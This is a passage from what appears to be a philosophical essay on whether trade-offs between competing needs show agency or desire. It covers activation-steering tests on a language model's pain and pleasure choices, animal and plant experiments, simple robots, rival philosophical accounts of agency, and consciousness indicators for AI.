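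To do so, they subtracted the average activations for pain prompts from those for pleasure prompts, which gave a direction from pain to pleasure. They shifted the activations at the end of the prompt far along this direction or against it, and measured how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3. Without a shift, the average preference corresponds to a 78% chance of choosing 2 when only those two options are counted. The table gives their results for four layers, converted in the same way.

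| Layer | Chance of 2 after a push towards pleasure | Chance of 2 after a push towards pain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 44% |
| 13 | 64% | 86% |
| 14 | 92% | 55% |
| 15 | 90% | 42% |

The pushes clearly changed the choice, though in layer 13 they shifted it the opposite way. Small pushes had almost no effect. As a check, Bianco and Shiller also pushed the activations at layer 15 along a direction that directly favours the answer 2 over 3, which changed the model's preference roughly 40 to 50 times as much.

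The direction of the effect is harder to interpret. In the pain prompts, option 3 is the painful one, so a stronger aversion to pain should make the model choose 2 more often. But at three of the four layers, a push towards pain made it choose 2 less often. Choosing 2 less often makes sense in the pleasure prompts, because a model that no longer registers the pleasure has no reason to give up a point for it. The figures are averages over prompts, however, so they cannot show whether the push acted like a change in what was at stake or only made the model favour one digit.

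The model also seems to depend very little on the information at the places tested. When Bianco and Shiller replaced the activations at the end of the prompt in layer 15 with the average for pain or for pleasure, the model's preference between 2 and 3 did not change. When they removed only the part along the direction from pain to pleasure, the chance of choosing 2 fell from 78% to about 76%. In the nematode, by contrast, removing a single tyramine receptor made fed worms cross a barrier that normally kept them in. The model may use information from earlier words in the prompt or from the 26 layers that the study left out.

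A sharper experiment would find the direction using texts unrelated to games, such as descriptions of injuries and good meals, and then apply it in games where the pain is attached sometimes to option 2 and sometimes to option 3. If a push towards pain made the model avoid whichever option led to pain, and give up more points to do so, the internal state would be working as an aversion rather than a preference for a digit. A critic could still say that the aversion belongs to a character the model is playing. To answer that, researchers would have to test whether the same state affects the model's behaviour when it writes code or sorts data, where there is no character to be in pain.

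## Whether moving oneself requires trading inclinations

A language model that gives up a point to avoid stated pain has no body to move. An animal has one, and an argument from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, holds that having only one body is what forces it to choose between its needs:

1. A self-mover has several needs.
2. Its body can go only one way at a time.
3. Its needs sometimes call for different movements.
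4. Therefore something must settle which need prevails.

McFarland and Sibly argued in 1975 that all of an animal's motives must share one final path to behaviour, and Cabanac borrowed their case for a common currency. Neuroscientists and robot designers now call the resulting problem action selection. *Introduction. Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) defines it as the task of resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives.

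*The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) illustrates the task of choosing between behaviours with an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, or urgency, that depends on the animal's surroundings, such as whether food is nearby, and on the state of its body, such as how much energy it has stored. The animal does whichever is most urgent. It switches from feeding to drinking as it gets thirstier, and even a fairly weak threat interrupts both. This animal can make trade-offs, because the hungrier it is, the stronger a threat has to be to interrupt its meal, but a self-moving organism need not work this way.

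### Movers with one need

An engineer can build a self-mover with a single inclination. Suppose a small battery-powered vehicle has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. When the light is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the light. The battery powers the vehicle and the wiring steers it, so it meets the definition of a self-mover. Two lamps could pull it in different directions, but the two pulls would differ only in the amount of light, because the vehicle has no other inclination to trade against its inclination towards light.

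A defender of the argument could restrict it to living things, which all need energy and can be harmed. Some evidence suggests that organisms with a single inclination are at least rare. In 2003 the philosopher Kim Sterelny proposed that the simplest agents respond in one specific way to one feature of their surroundings when one signal triggers the response. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, objects that Sterelny relied on an outdated tradition in ethology. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen had described "fixed action patterns", inherited sequences of movement that, once triggered, tend to run to completion. Later studies found that many standard examples, including the pecking of pigeons and the mating rituals of birds, vary more than this and respond to more than one stimulus.

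Pollon also looked for single-purpose behaviour in very simple organisms. *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a single-celled alga that steers with an eyespot and two whip-like flagella. It swims towards moderate light, which it needs for photosynthesis, and away from light strong enough to injure or kill it, so a single signal is relevant to two needs. Pollon argues that this alga and *Daphnia pulex*, a tiny crustacean that moves up and down in the water each day, adjust their swimming to reach the best overall position given several features of their surroundings that affect their survival.

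Two species are a small sample, although Pollon chose them because biologists use them as models for many others. The criticism of fixed action patterns also supports a weaker conclusion than the argument needs, because a bird whose courtship varies with several stimuli may still be serving one need.

An organism may have several needs without having an inclination for each of them. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*, reviews experiments on the marine flatworm *Notoplana*. An intact worm stops feeding after a few large pieces of food, but a worm without a brain goes on passing food towards its mouth even when its gut is full. It presumably still needs to stop, but that need no longer affects what it does. When the experimenters left the brain in place and cut the main rear nerves on one side, the worm fed like a brainless worm on that side and normally on the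 other. The argument requires organisms to have several inclinations, and the fact that every organism has several needs does not establish that they do.

An organism that moves itself might be an agent even if it has only one inclination. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, attribute some agency to a bacterium that follows a single food gradient, because structures inside the bacterium control its flagella. In their view, an organism has more agency the more goal-directed systems it has and the more levels of control those systems contain. A dung beetle, for example, keeps a straight course by the polarised light of the sky, and it has other systems for steering round obstacles and detecting mates. These systems would add to its agency even if they never conflicted. This standard is permissive, since Babcock and McShea also grant some agency to a hurricane, but anyone who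 accepts it cannot also hold that an agent must make trade-offs.

### One body, but several things to do

The premise that a body can go only one way at a time applies only to travelling, and an animal can often do something else while it travels. As Redgrave and colleagues point out, most people can walk and chew gum at the same time. Competition for one set of muscles usually leaves the other muscles free, so separate mechanisms could control those. Some combinations are still unwise, such as walking forwards while looking backwards.

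The jellyfish *Aurelia aurita* has a physical division of this kind. One network of nerve cells contracts the bell for swimming, and a more diffuse one coordinates local feeding movements. The two have few connections, though activity in the feeding network can slow or speed up the swimming rhythm. A slime mould can extend in two directions at once. The premise is most convincing for an animal with a compact body that must go to different places to meet different needs.

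An animal's needs might never arise together. Suppose an animal feeds only at high tide and looks for mates only at low tide. It uses the same body for both, but it never has to choose between them.

A timer can also take the place of a comparison when two signals do conflict. Prescott and Carl Ibbotson built a robot to reproduce the looping trails that animals left on the sea floor more than 540 million years ago. The robot lays a strip of paper as it moves and follows the strip with light sensors on two arms. If both arms controlled the motors at once, their signals would conflict and the robot would go off course. A timer therefore gives control to one arm for 30 seconds and then to the other, so the robot never compares the strength of the two signals. Each switch makes the robot turn back alongside its own trail.

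Few animals could live entirely by a timetable, because a predator may appear during a meal. We can therefore reasonably expect most animals to have conflicting inclinations, though this depends on the world they live in and does not follow from their ability to move.

### Settling a conflict without trading

When an organism is inclined toward two different movements, its body still moves in one direction or stays where it is. The same is true of a rag pulled in different directions by two currents. In this minimal sense, every conflict has an outcome, and an organism needs no special capacity to produce one.

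An animal can move itself even if it switches between inclinations inefficiently. Redgrave and colleagues describe a problem called dithering, in which an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty keeps alternating between food and water. A drink leaves it slightly hungrier than it is thirsty, so it goes to eat. Eating then leaves it slightly thirstier than it is hungry, so it goes back to the water. If the food and water are far apart, it will spend most of its time walking. The remedy is to strengthen whichever behaviour is under way, so that the animal persists for a while before it switches.

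The organism also doesn't need a separate part to settle which inclination it acts on. In the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, the same giant nerve fibres carry one kind of impulse for slow swimming and another for rapid escape. Escape can override slow swimming, yet Prescott finds no structure in the animal that specialises in selecting actions.

Larger nervous systems may need a central switch to select among competing behaviours. If each of ten behaviours inhibits all the others directly, this takes 10 × 9 = 90 connections, and an eleventh behaviour adds 20 more. If each behaviour instead has one connection to a central switch and one back from it, ten behaviours take only 20 connections, and an eleventh adds 2. Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, are such a switch. Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues add in *Simulated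 Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* that these structures need a suitable background level of dopamine to work well.

Prescott suggests that central selection may have been a "forced move" in vertebrate evolution, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for a solution that strong constraints impose. But the constraint here is the resources needed to wire a large brain, and a small self-mover need not face this constraint.

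The word "prevails" in the argument's conclusion is also too strong. If Pollon is right about simple swimmers, neither need has to prevail, because the organism can trade one off against the other by settling at a position that partly satisfies both. The simulated bacteria between two attractants did much the same.

A fixed order of priority can also settle a conflict without a trade-off. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks designed a control system called the subsumption architecture, in which behaviours form layers and each layer can block only those below it. The trail-making robot uses a similar order. Turning away from an existing trail suppresses turning towards it, and turning towards it suppresses moving straight ahead.

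An animal can respond to both the food signal F and the danger signal D from the crayfish example without trading one against the other. Suppose it retreats whenever D is above 2 and otherwise approaches any food it detects. When D is 3, it retreats whether F is 6 or 6,000. It still feeds when there is little danger, but neither hunger nor better food changes the level of danger at which it gives up the food.

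Prescott suggests that the two nerve networks of *Aurelia* could be a natural example of the subsumption architecture, with the feeding network as the higher layer. But the jellyfish may not have a fixed order of priority, because the feeding network might inhibit swimming more strongly when there is more food. To find out, experimenters would have to vary the food and measure how much danger it takes to make the animal swim away.

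A fixed order of priority would be fatal in some surroundings. If there were always a slight danger, an animal that fled from every danger above 2 might starve. According to Redgrave and colleagues, fixed priorities suit robots with a few goals, but a good order becomes harder to choose as the number of goals grows, and adult vertebrates appear to select their actions more flexibly. A fixed order can also serve an animal well. Blood-feeding leeches, for example, probably benefit from putting feeding first.

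### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The argument from one body seems to establish that self-movers must trade inclinations because its conclusion can mean three different things.

- **A conflict must have an outcome.** This is true, but it is true of the rag as well.
- **The outcome must vary with what is at stake.** This is the claim that self-movers make trade-offs, and the vehicle and the robot are exceptions to it. A defender could add that the best choice changes with hunger and danger, and that organisms unable to adjust tended to die out. Both additions are plausible for many animals. But they would make trade-offs a common product of evolution, which is a weaker claim than that self-movement requires them.
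- **The outcome must depend on desires.** None of the premises mentions an organism representing what it is after. Salience, in the account by Redgrave and colleagues, is a level of support for a behaviour, and a common currency need only make those levels comparable. Nerve cells could do this by how fast they fire.

### Trading while rooted in place

If rooted organisms also make trade-offs, observing a trade-off would not show that an organism moves itself, even if every self-moving organism made them. Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik, Hagai Shemesh and their colleagues tested pea plants whose roots they had split between two pots. The University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016) reports that the plants grew more roots in the pot with more nutrients. The researchers then gave both pots the same average nutrient concentration, but kept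 it steady in one and varied it in the other. After three months they weighed the roots in each pot, according to The Scientist's *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*.

The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average nutrient level was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the steady pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher. The researchers had predicted this reversal from theories of how people and animals respond to risk. The University of Oxford explains the reasoning with a stranded traveller who needs $900 to get home and can either take $800 or toss a coin for $1,000. The toss pays only $500 on average, but it is the traveller's only chance of getting home. Similarly, a plant that cannot thrive on the average nutrient level may do better by growing roots where the level varies and is sometimes higher.

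It is debatable whether this is a motivational trade-off. Both pots had the same average nutrient concentration, so the plants gave up steadiness for a chance of more nutrients, or the reverse, but never had to accept a lower average. The result fits the definition only if steadiness counts as a good in itself. Experimenters could test this by gradually lowering the concentration in the steady pot to see how much a well-supplied plant would give up for steadiness.

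The plants may not detect that one pot varies more. Kacelnik says the team does not know how the plants sense variance, or whether their physiology is specifically adapted to risk. A fixed growth rule could produce the same reversal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at nutrient levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, roots grow by 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 units. At an average level of 1, roots in a steady pot grow by 1 unit, while roots in a pot that alternates between 0 and 2 grow by an average of 2. At an average level of 3, roots in the steady pot grow by 7, while roots in a pot that alternates between 2 and 4 grow by an average of 6. The preference reverses in this example even though each root responds only to the nutrients around it and nothing in the plant compares the two pots.

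If the plants do make a trade-off, it is because they have to divide a limited amount of growth, not because they have one body that can go only one way, since their roots grow in both pots. Redgrave and colleagues likewise define a selection problem as competition for a restricted resource, which can be attention or another mental resource as well as muscles. Scarcity is thus the more general source of trade-offs, and a body that can be in only one place is one example of it.

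A pea plant's roots move as they grow, but the plant as a whole stays where it is. If growth towards nutrients counted as self-movement, nearly every plant would be a self-mover, and the claim would no longer be about the difference between organisms that travel and those that stay put.

The table below classifies cases by whether they move themselves and whether they trade one inclination against another. The only clear examples of self-movers that make no trade-offs are machines. It would be hard to show that an organism makes none, because one with a fixed priority between getting food and avoiding danger might still trade food against warmth.

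| | Makes trade-offs | Makes no trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves itself | Nematodes, slime moulds, hermit crabs | The light-seeking vehicle, the trail-making robot |
| Does not move itself | Some language models; pea plants, if steadiness counts as a good | A thermostat |

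## When competing responses count as competing desires

A hungry nematode that crosses a copper barrier has at least two competing inclinations. These are competing desires only if each represents its goal, so that the push across the barrier is in some sense about the food on the other side. Most philosophers who write about simple organisms ask instead whether the worm acts at all. Several think an organism can act without desires, so they could count the crossing as an action while denying that the worm wanted anything.

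Standards for agency vary a great deal. As Moss explains in *Concepts of Agency* (2024), the philosopher Samir Okasha arranges them between two extremes. The lower standard counts anything whose movement has an internal source as an agent, so every self-mover is an agent by definition, however many inclinations it has. The upper standard requires an action to express a prior mental intention, so even an elaborate trade-off is not an action unless the animal intended it.

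### Acting without representing anything

In 2009 the philosopher Tyler Burge proposed one of the less demanding standards. In Desmond's summary, Burge understands primitive agency as functional behaviour by the whole organism, which need not represent anything. The case for this view is that swimming differs from drifting whether or not the swimmer has a mind. The whole cell travels when *E. coli* prolongs a run towards serine, but only part of the cell is at work when an enzyme removes phosphate from CheY.

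Burge also holds that the behaviour must come from the organism's "central behavioural capacities". Pollon considers several readings of this phrase, including one that takes the centre to be the cell nucleus and another that takes it to be the central nervous system. Both would exclude bacteria, which have neither. Pollon concludes that no observation could refute Burge's account and that it is therefore trivial. This is too harsh if the account is a definition, because observations don't refute definitions. But a definition should at least let an observer classify a bacterium, and this one doesn't until somebody settles what "central" means.

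Competition between inclinations plays no part in Burge's account, since an organism with a single need could qualify as an agent. Pollon makes it central, and of all the views in this debate, his comes closest to treating the motivational trade-off as agency itself. He holds that any account of agency across living things should neither require nor exclude representation, because nobody yet knows which organisms have it. It should also treat actions as goal-directed movements, distinguish them from other behaviour such as twitches, and show how human action is continuous with them. As his account of agency, he proposes "utopic behaviour", meaning movement towards the best overall place, given several features of the surroundings that matter to the organism and often compete.

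However, a fixed rule can also find a good compromise. The simulated bacteria between two attractants needed only a sum of two terms to settle where the two pulls cancelled. Pollon can accept this because he does not require representation. Real *E. coli* are a harder case for him. They gather first at a strong attractant that provides them with little nutrition, so the place where a cell's inclinations balance need not be the best place for the cell.

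Catherine Read and Agnes Szokolszky also do without representation, but they limit agency to animals. In *What Animals Can Do* (2024), they build on the psychologist James Gibson's theory that animals perceive directly, without an inner picture, what their surroundings allow them to do. They argue that an animal can act or not act, whereas a plant cannot stop metabolising, and they classify a plant's movement towards light as a metabolic process. But an animal can't stop metabolising either. To show that animals have something plants lack, they would have to compare similar cases, such as an animal that stays put and a plant that puts out fewer roots, and explain why only the animal has refrained from anything.

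### The power to refrain

Helen Steward, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, gives the fullest account of what refraining involves. In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she borrows the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus's distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because under the right conditions it must dissolve. Raising an arm is a two-way power, because a person can raise it or not while everything else stays the same. Steward counts only things with two-way powers as agents.

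She had already set out four conditions for agency in *Animal Agency* (Steward, 2009):

- An agent can move at least some parts of its body.
- It is a centre of some form of subjectivity.
- It has at least rudimentary states such as wanting, trying or perceiving.
- It settles some of its body's movements itself, which means that nothing beforehand made those movements inevitable.

The second condition ties agency to something like sentience, which most of the other writers keep separate from agency. The third allows an animal to want things without having beliefs. Donald Davidson had argued that a creature without language has no beliefs and therefore cannot act intentionally. Steward replies that people explain a cockerel's walk across the yard by saying that it wants shade, without committing themselves to the cockerel having any beliefs.

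Steward supports this with research on infants. Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the obstacle was then removed, the infants looked longer at the same jump than at a straight approach, as if they had expected the circle to take the more efficient route. Only at 18 to 24 months do children begin to understand pretence, which is an early sign that they attribute beliefs and similar states to others. Steward infers that people have a basic concept of an agent that does not depend on the concept of belief. But the experiment is evidence about how humans think, not about cockerels. The infants applied the concept to a circle on a screen, which had no goals.

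Steward accepts that first impressions can be wrong. Her example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs and looks purposeful under a microscope. She argues that once researchers find that a few simple equations govern its movement, nothing is left for a paramecium "self" to do. The same reasoning would exclude *E. coli*. She then asks whether worms and insects might be excluded too, and after them cows, sheep and people. She thinks there is plenty to stop the whole idea of agency from collapsing, but she does not say which organisms the argument would not exclude. She even allows that perhaps no animal, including humans, meets all four conditions.

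In her magazine article, Steward is more willing to credit small animals with agency. A dog can decide whether to urinate now or run after a stick. A spider has less freedom, but may still choose where to build its web. She describes a jumping spider, *Portia*, that tried and failed to lure another spider from the centre of its web. It disappeared for about an hour, reappeared on a rock above the web, and swung down on a thread to eat its prey. Steward argues that instinct gave *Portia* its goal but the spider settled how to pursue it. She thinks agency evolved in creatures with complex and sometimes competing goals, because they face problems that may have no single best answer. Competing inclinations therefore give an animal something to settle, though a fixed rule could still determine the outcome.

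The argument from equations is in tension with the rest of her view. She criticises scientists for assuming that an explanation in terms of neurons or chemicals replaces one in terms of agents, yet she treats the chemical explanation of the paramecium as doing just that. She could answer that the paramecium never had any states resembling wanting. But then it is excluded because it lacks those states, and the simplicity of the equations is only evidence that it lacks them. A nematode's tyramine loop would count against the worm only if it left no role for anything like wanting, and knowing the circuit is not enough to settle whether it does.

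No experiment on trade-offs can test Steward's fourth condition. Ghosh and colleagues attribute part of the variation among their worms to a neuron whose activity fluctuates at random. If that is right, the same worm in the same conditions might leave the fructose ring or stay, so its leaving is not inevitable. But then chance, not the worm, would settle whether it leaves. Steward needs a third possibility besides necessity and chance, and counting crossings could not reveal it. Philosophers who think an action can be both inevitable and the agent's own would drop this condition and might keep the other three.

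### Choices that evolution has left open

Desmond also wants the organism itself to be the cause of its behaviour, but he contrasts this with natural selection instead of physical necessity. Suppose that each combination of stimuli, Γ, produces one behaviour, B, so that

B = f(Γ)

If the function f breaks down into commands such as "if you see this, do that", natural selection could have shaped every command, and we would not need to mention an agent. In Desmond's term, selection has "pre-decided" the behaviour. The rule wF − D > 0 breaks down this way. So does a rule for swimming up a food gradient, which is why Desmond does not accept goal-directed behaviour as sufficient for agency.

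Desmond models agency on a judge passing sentence. One judge weighs the offender's intentions and previous convictions without knowing in advance what the sentence will be. Another consults a table that takes 25% off the sentence if three criteria apply and 30% if four do. The second judge only calculates, and whoever wrote the table did the deliberating. On this account, an organism deliberates when its inherited goals conflict and leave open what it should do. As a lion approaches a feeding gazelle, the gazelle's inclinations to feed and to flee may at some point balance. The gazelle might then change its angle of view, or move a short distance and see whether the lion follows. Desmond regards this kind of searching as the most straightforward sign of agency.

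But a fixed rule could also produce the searching. Suppose that the food is worth 6 to the gazelle and that the danger is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Staying then brings either 2 or −2, which averages 0, the same as fleeing. If the gazelle loses 0.5 by taking a closer look but learns how great the danger is, it can stay when the danger is 4 and flee when it is 8. That brings an average of 1, or 0.5 after subtracting the loss. Selection could therefore favour gazelles that look whenever the options are nearly equal. Desmond allows that the capacity to deliberate may itself have evolved, but says that the decision is then up to the organism rather than selection. In this example, however, the inherited rule already determines what the gazelle does in every case.

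Desmond applies the model to peahens, which respond to at least seven features of a peacock's display, including the number of eyespots and the frequency at which the feathers vibrate. A male with too few eyespots has almost no chance, but no single feature guarantees that a peahen will accept him. Peahens also seem choosier than the differences in the males' fitness would explain. He takes this as a reason to think that they deliberate, but accepts that the discovery of another cue could overturn the conclusion.

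Behaviour that selection doesn't explain is weak evidence that an organism made a decision. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, point out that evolved mechanisms misfire, as when insects lay eggs on car bonnets that they apparently mistake for water. This behaviour goes against what selection favoured, but it gives no reason to think the insect weighed any options.

Desmond uses *E. coli* to illustrate deliberation but does not conclude that the bacterium deliberates. Its cells can pause when opposing stimuli act on their receptors, and he asks whether the cell or natural selection determines how the pause ends. He suggests that the answer depends partly on whether the arrangement of receptors is unique to the individual cell or inherited. The experiment with two attractants gives some evidence against deliberation, because the cells' direction followed from their ratio of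 receptors, which followed from the density of the culture. The ratio may also vary by chance from cell to cell, but Desmond says that a random choice is not deliberation, so this variation leaves little room for a bacterium to decide either.

He also thinks observers should ask whether a single behaviour is an action, rather than whether an organism is an agent, since even a person is not acting when she falls.

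### Drives, preferences and control

Burge, Pollon and Desmond do not require an organism to represent the outcome it pursues, while Steward requires at least rudimentary states such as wanting or trying. Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) distinguishes drives, which are internal states such as thirst that reflect a bodily need and push the animal to act on it, from preferences, which represent a state of the world that the animal is trying to bring about. Only a preference is a desire in the sense defined at the start, so hunger and thirst can compete as drives in an animal that has no preferences.

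Sterelny doubted that his evolutionary account of belief would also explain preferences. Predators and prey hide and mislead, so an animal does better by combining many cues than by relying on one. It has no such deception to overcome when its own body signals thirst, so a simple internal signal should be enough. David Spurrett replied in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) that internal signals are imperfect too, and that even if they were perfect, an animal that already tracks many things in the world would benefit from tracking what each is worth.

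The rats kept pressing for a sweet solution after their thirst had gone, which gives Spurrett some support. Their bodies presumably signalled the change in thirst accurately, but they still had to learn separately what the solution was now worth. The distinction between drive and preference matters here because the rats' drive had changed while their preference had not.

Tomasello requires control instead. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), in a passage that Desmond quotes, he writes that an agent does not just "aim and shoot" at its goals but adjusts its actions as the situation unfolds, by making informed decisions about what will work best. To do this, the agent must compare what it perceives with its goal, which is a form of feedback, and be able to inhibit an action. Feedback alone would be a very weak requirement, since a thermostat has it, and Desmond objects that any process of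 negative feedback could be written as an algorithm. Tomasello's criterion therefore depends largely on what counts as inhibition. The feeding leech qualifies if suppression is enough, but if restraint is required, there is much less evidence, and even the cuttlefish that waited for shrimp may never have had a stronger inclination to resist.

### The case against biological agency

DiFrisco and Gawne think the search for agency in simple organisms is a mistake. They argue mainly against the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

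DiFrisco and Gawne distinguish two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which selection explains. The other depends on an animal's ability to represent goals and exists only in some lineages with complex nervous systems, perhaps very few. They argue that once biologists have accounted for both, yeast, ferns and mammals share no further kind of goal-directedness for the word "agency" to name.

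They also object to how defenders identify goals. Some define a goal as a state that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. But multicellular organisms reliably reach death from many starting points, and nobody thinks death is their goal. To explain behaviour by a goal, a biologist needs evidence of the goal other than the outcome of the behaviour. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the biologist infers the goal from what the organism did and then uses the goal to explain what it did.

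They also reject the argument that simpler ancestors must have had a lesser degree of agency because agency evolved gradually. They point out that flight evolved gradually in birds, but that it does not help to say birds' wingless ancestors could fly a little. DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, maintained this position in Quanta Magazine (2026), saying that agency is a psychological concept and that extending it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

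In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to mechanistic explanations. He compares agency with photosynthesis, a word biologists still use even though they can describe the process as light absorption and electron transfer. Agency, he argues, is likewise a real phenomenon that arises from mechanisms. It also doesn't compete with natural selection, which explains why foxes chase hares but not why this fox lets this hare go. The fox might not be hungry enough, or might have young to look after. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how an animal sets its goals and resolves conflicts between them.

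This is a good answer to the claim that selection makes talk of agency unnecessary. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about research, because neuroscientists have been explaining how animals resolve such conflicts without a theory of agency. Ghosh and colleagues found the tyramine loop by silencing neurons and removing receptors, which did not require them to call the worm an agent. Ball hopes for general principles that would apply to the fox, the worm and perhaps robots, but he has not yet produced one. He also concedes that attributing desire-based choices to all organisms would go beyond the evidence, so he disagrees with DiFrisco and Gawne about agency but hardly at all about desire.

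Others defend the word on different grounds. Bourrat and Barron (2026) argue in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, although they may leave things out. *Mind Everywhere*, a two-part article on goal-directedness, makes the bolder claim that its framework has prompted experiments that existing approaches cannot adequately explain or extend, though its second part allows that some low-level processes, such as keeping a bodily state constant, may need no mention of agency.

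In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets a stricter test than usefulness. A scientific account of agency should locate agency among causes and show that explanations cannot do without it. Bourrat and Barron's appeal to brevity does not meet the second requirement, because a longer explanation without agency would still be available.

The experiments on rats come closer to meeting that standard, and they also counter the charge of circularity. DiFrisco and Gawne hold that, for creatures that cannot report their mental states, there is no empirical basis for attributing goals beyond those that selection explains. Outcome devaluation provides such a basis without a report. It tests a prediction about new behaviour based on the attributed goal, and the prediction can fail, as it did once lever pressing had become a habit. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this and say that rats are among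 the few animals with cognitive goals. Nobody has obtained a comparable result with a bacterium, so their case against agency is stronger for single cells than for non-human mammals.

### Four organisms compared

The table shows how each standard would classify four organisms. Few of the writers discuss all four, so most entries come from applying a writer's criterion to the experiments on trade-offs and devaluation.

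| Writer and standard | Bacterium | Nematode | Bee | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burge: functional behaviour by the whole organism | Yes, unless it needs a nucleus or nervous system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pollon: moves to the best overall place | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Read and Szokolszky: an animal that can start an action or not | Not an animal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steward: settles its own movements | No | Open | Open | Probably |
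| Desmond: weighs goals where selection has left the choice open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Sterelny: has preferences as well as drives | No | No evidence | Open | Yes, until pressing becomes a habit |
| Tomasello: controls and can inhibit its actions | No | Probably not | Open | Probably |
| DiFrisco and Gawne: has cognitive goals | No | No | Probably not | Open |

Much of the disagreement is over whether an agent has to represent anything. Sterelny's preferences and DiFrisco and Gawne's cognitive goals require representation, while Burge and Pollon do not require it, and this alone accounts for most of the difference between their verdicts on the nematode. Experiments on representation could also change the most entries. A nematode that passed a devaluation test could reasonably be said to have preferences. So could a bee that combined separate memories of sugar and heat, though the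 case is less clear.

Burge, Steward and Desmond all require the whole organism to be responsible for the behaviour, but none of them offers a way to measure this. When a feeding leech does not respond to a touch, it is hard to tell whether the leech has ignored the touch or a few synapses have blocked its effect. One rough guide is how many other circumstances can alter the outcome. Desmond notes that a gazelle's decision to flee may depend on how hungry and fit it is, how good the grass is and whether it has young nearby. The leech does poorly by this guide, since it keeps feeding however much an experimenter prods it. But a formula with enough terms could include all the gazelle's circumstances, so the guide gives only differences of degree and does not separate organisms that settle the matter themselves from those in which a rule settles it.

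More experiments on the worm's circuit would not show whether "agent" adds anything to a description of the mechanism, because each finding could be described with or without the word. Defenders of the term need a prediction that applies to different kinds of organism. For example, they might derive from a theory of agency how hunger should change an animal's willingness to seek more information before it flees, then test this in crabs, bees and rats, whose nervous systems differ greatly. If the prediction held in all three, biologists would have a reason to group these animals together that they could not get from studying any single circuit.

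## What a trade-off can show about agency in animals and machines

How much a trade-off should raise our confidence that something is an agent depends on how common trade-offs are among agents compared with everything else. People who disagree about what an agent is can still ask how strong this evidence is.

Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 organisms are agents, so an organism picked at random has a 30% probability of being one. If 95% of the agents and 90% of the non-agents have some feature, then 285 agents and 630 non-agents have it. An organism with the feature has a 31% probability of being an agent, so finding the feature barely changes the estimate. If instead 80% of the agents and 10% of the non-agents have it, then 240 agents and 70 non-agents do, and the probability rises to 77%. The table adds two more invented features and gives the probability of agency for organisms that lack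 each feature.

| Agents with the feature | Non-agents with the feature | Probability of agency if present | Probability of agency if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 100% | 90% | 32% | 0% |
| 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

The strength of a positive result depends on the first percentage divided by the second. The starting odds are multiplied by this ratio. They start at 3 to 7, so a ratio of 8 raises them to 24 to 7, a probability of about 77%.

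The third row represents the view that nothing can be an agent without the capacity for trade-offs. If that view is right, an organism that lacks the capacity is not an agent, but having it is little evidence of agency if most non-agents have it too. The fourth row is more like a demanding test such as outcome devaluation. Passing would be good evidence of agency, but failing would be weaker evidence against it because many agents fail.

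Nobody knows the real percentages, and they depend on the standard of agency. If an agent must represent its goals, then slime moulds and simple learning programs are probably non-agents that make trade-offs, which raises the second percentage. On a standard as generous as Burge's, slime moulds are agents, and most of the remaining non-agents, such as rags in a stream, make no trade-offs. A trade-off then looks like a good marker of agency, but watching the organism steer itself already provides the evidence this standard requires.

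### What the published lists are evidence for

The main published lists that include trade-offs or something like them are meant to detect consciousness or sentience, not agency. In 2023 Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness for AI systems. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which builds on their work, they derived the indicators from scientific theories and concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reprints their indicator for agency. A system meets it if it learns from feedback to choose outputs that serve its goals, "especially where this involves flexible responsiveness to competing goals".

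Butlin, Long and colleagues emphasized competing goals because a system whose priorities shift with its needs may have to combine information about those needs and compare their importance. Conscious pleasure and displeasure might provide the scale for this comparison, as Cabanac proposed, so the emphasis on competing goals depends partly on his hypothesis. But Dulberg's simulated agents, which learned to balance four needs on a scale their designers wrote, seem to fully meet the indicator.

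The indicator also describes only how the system processes information, not whether anything is really at stake for it. A program that works to keep an "energy" number above zero would meet the indicator equally well whether reaching zero shut it down or had no effect on its power supply. Anyone who thinks an agent must act for its own sake will find the indicator too easy to meet.

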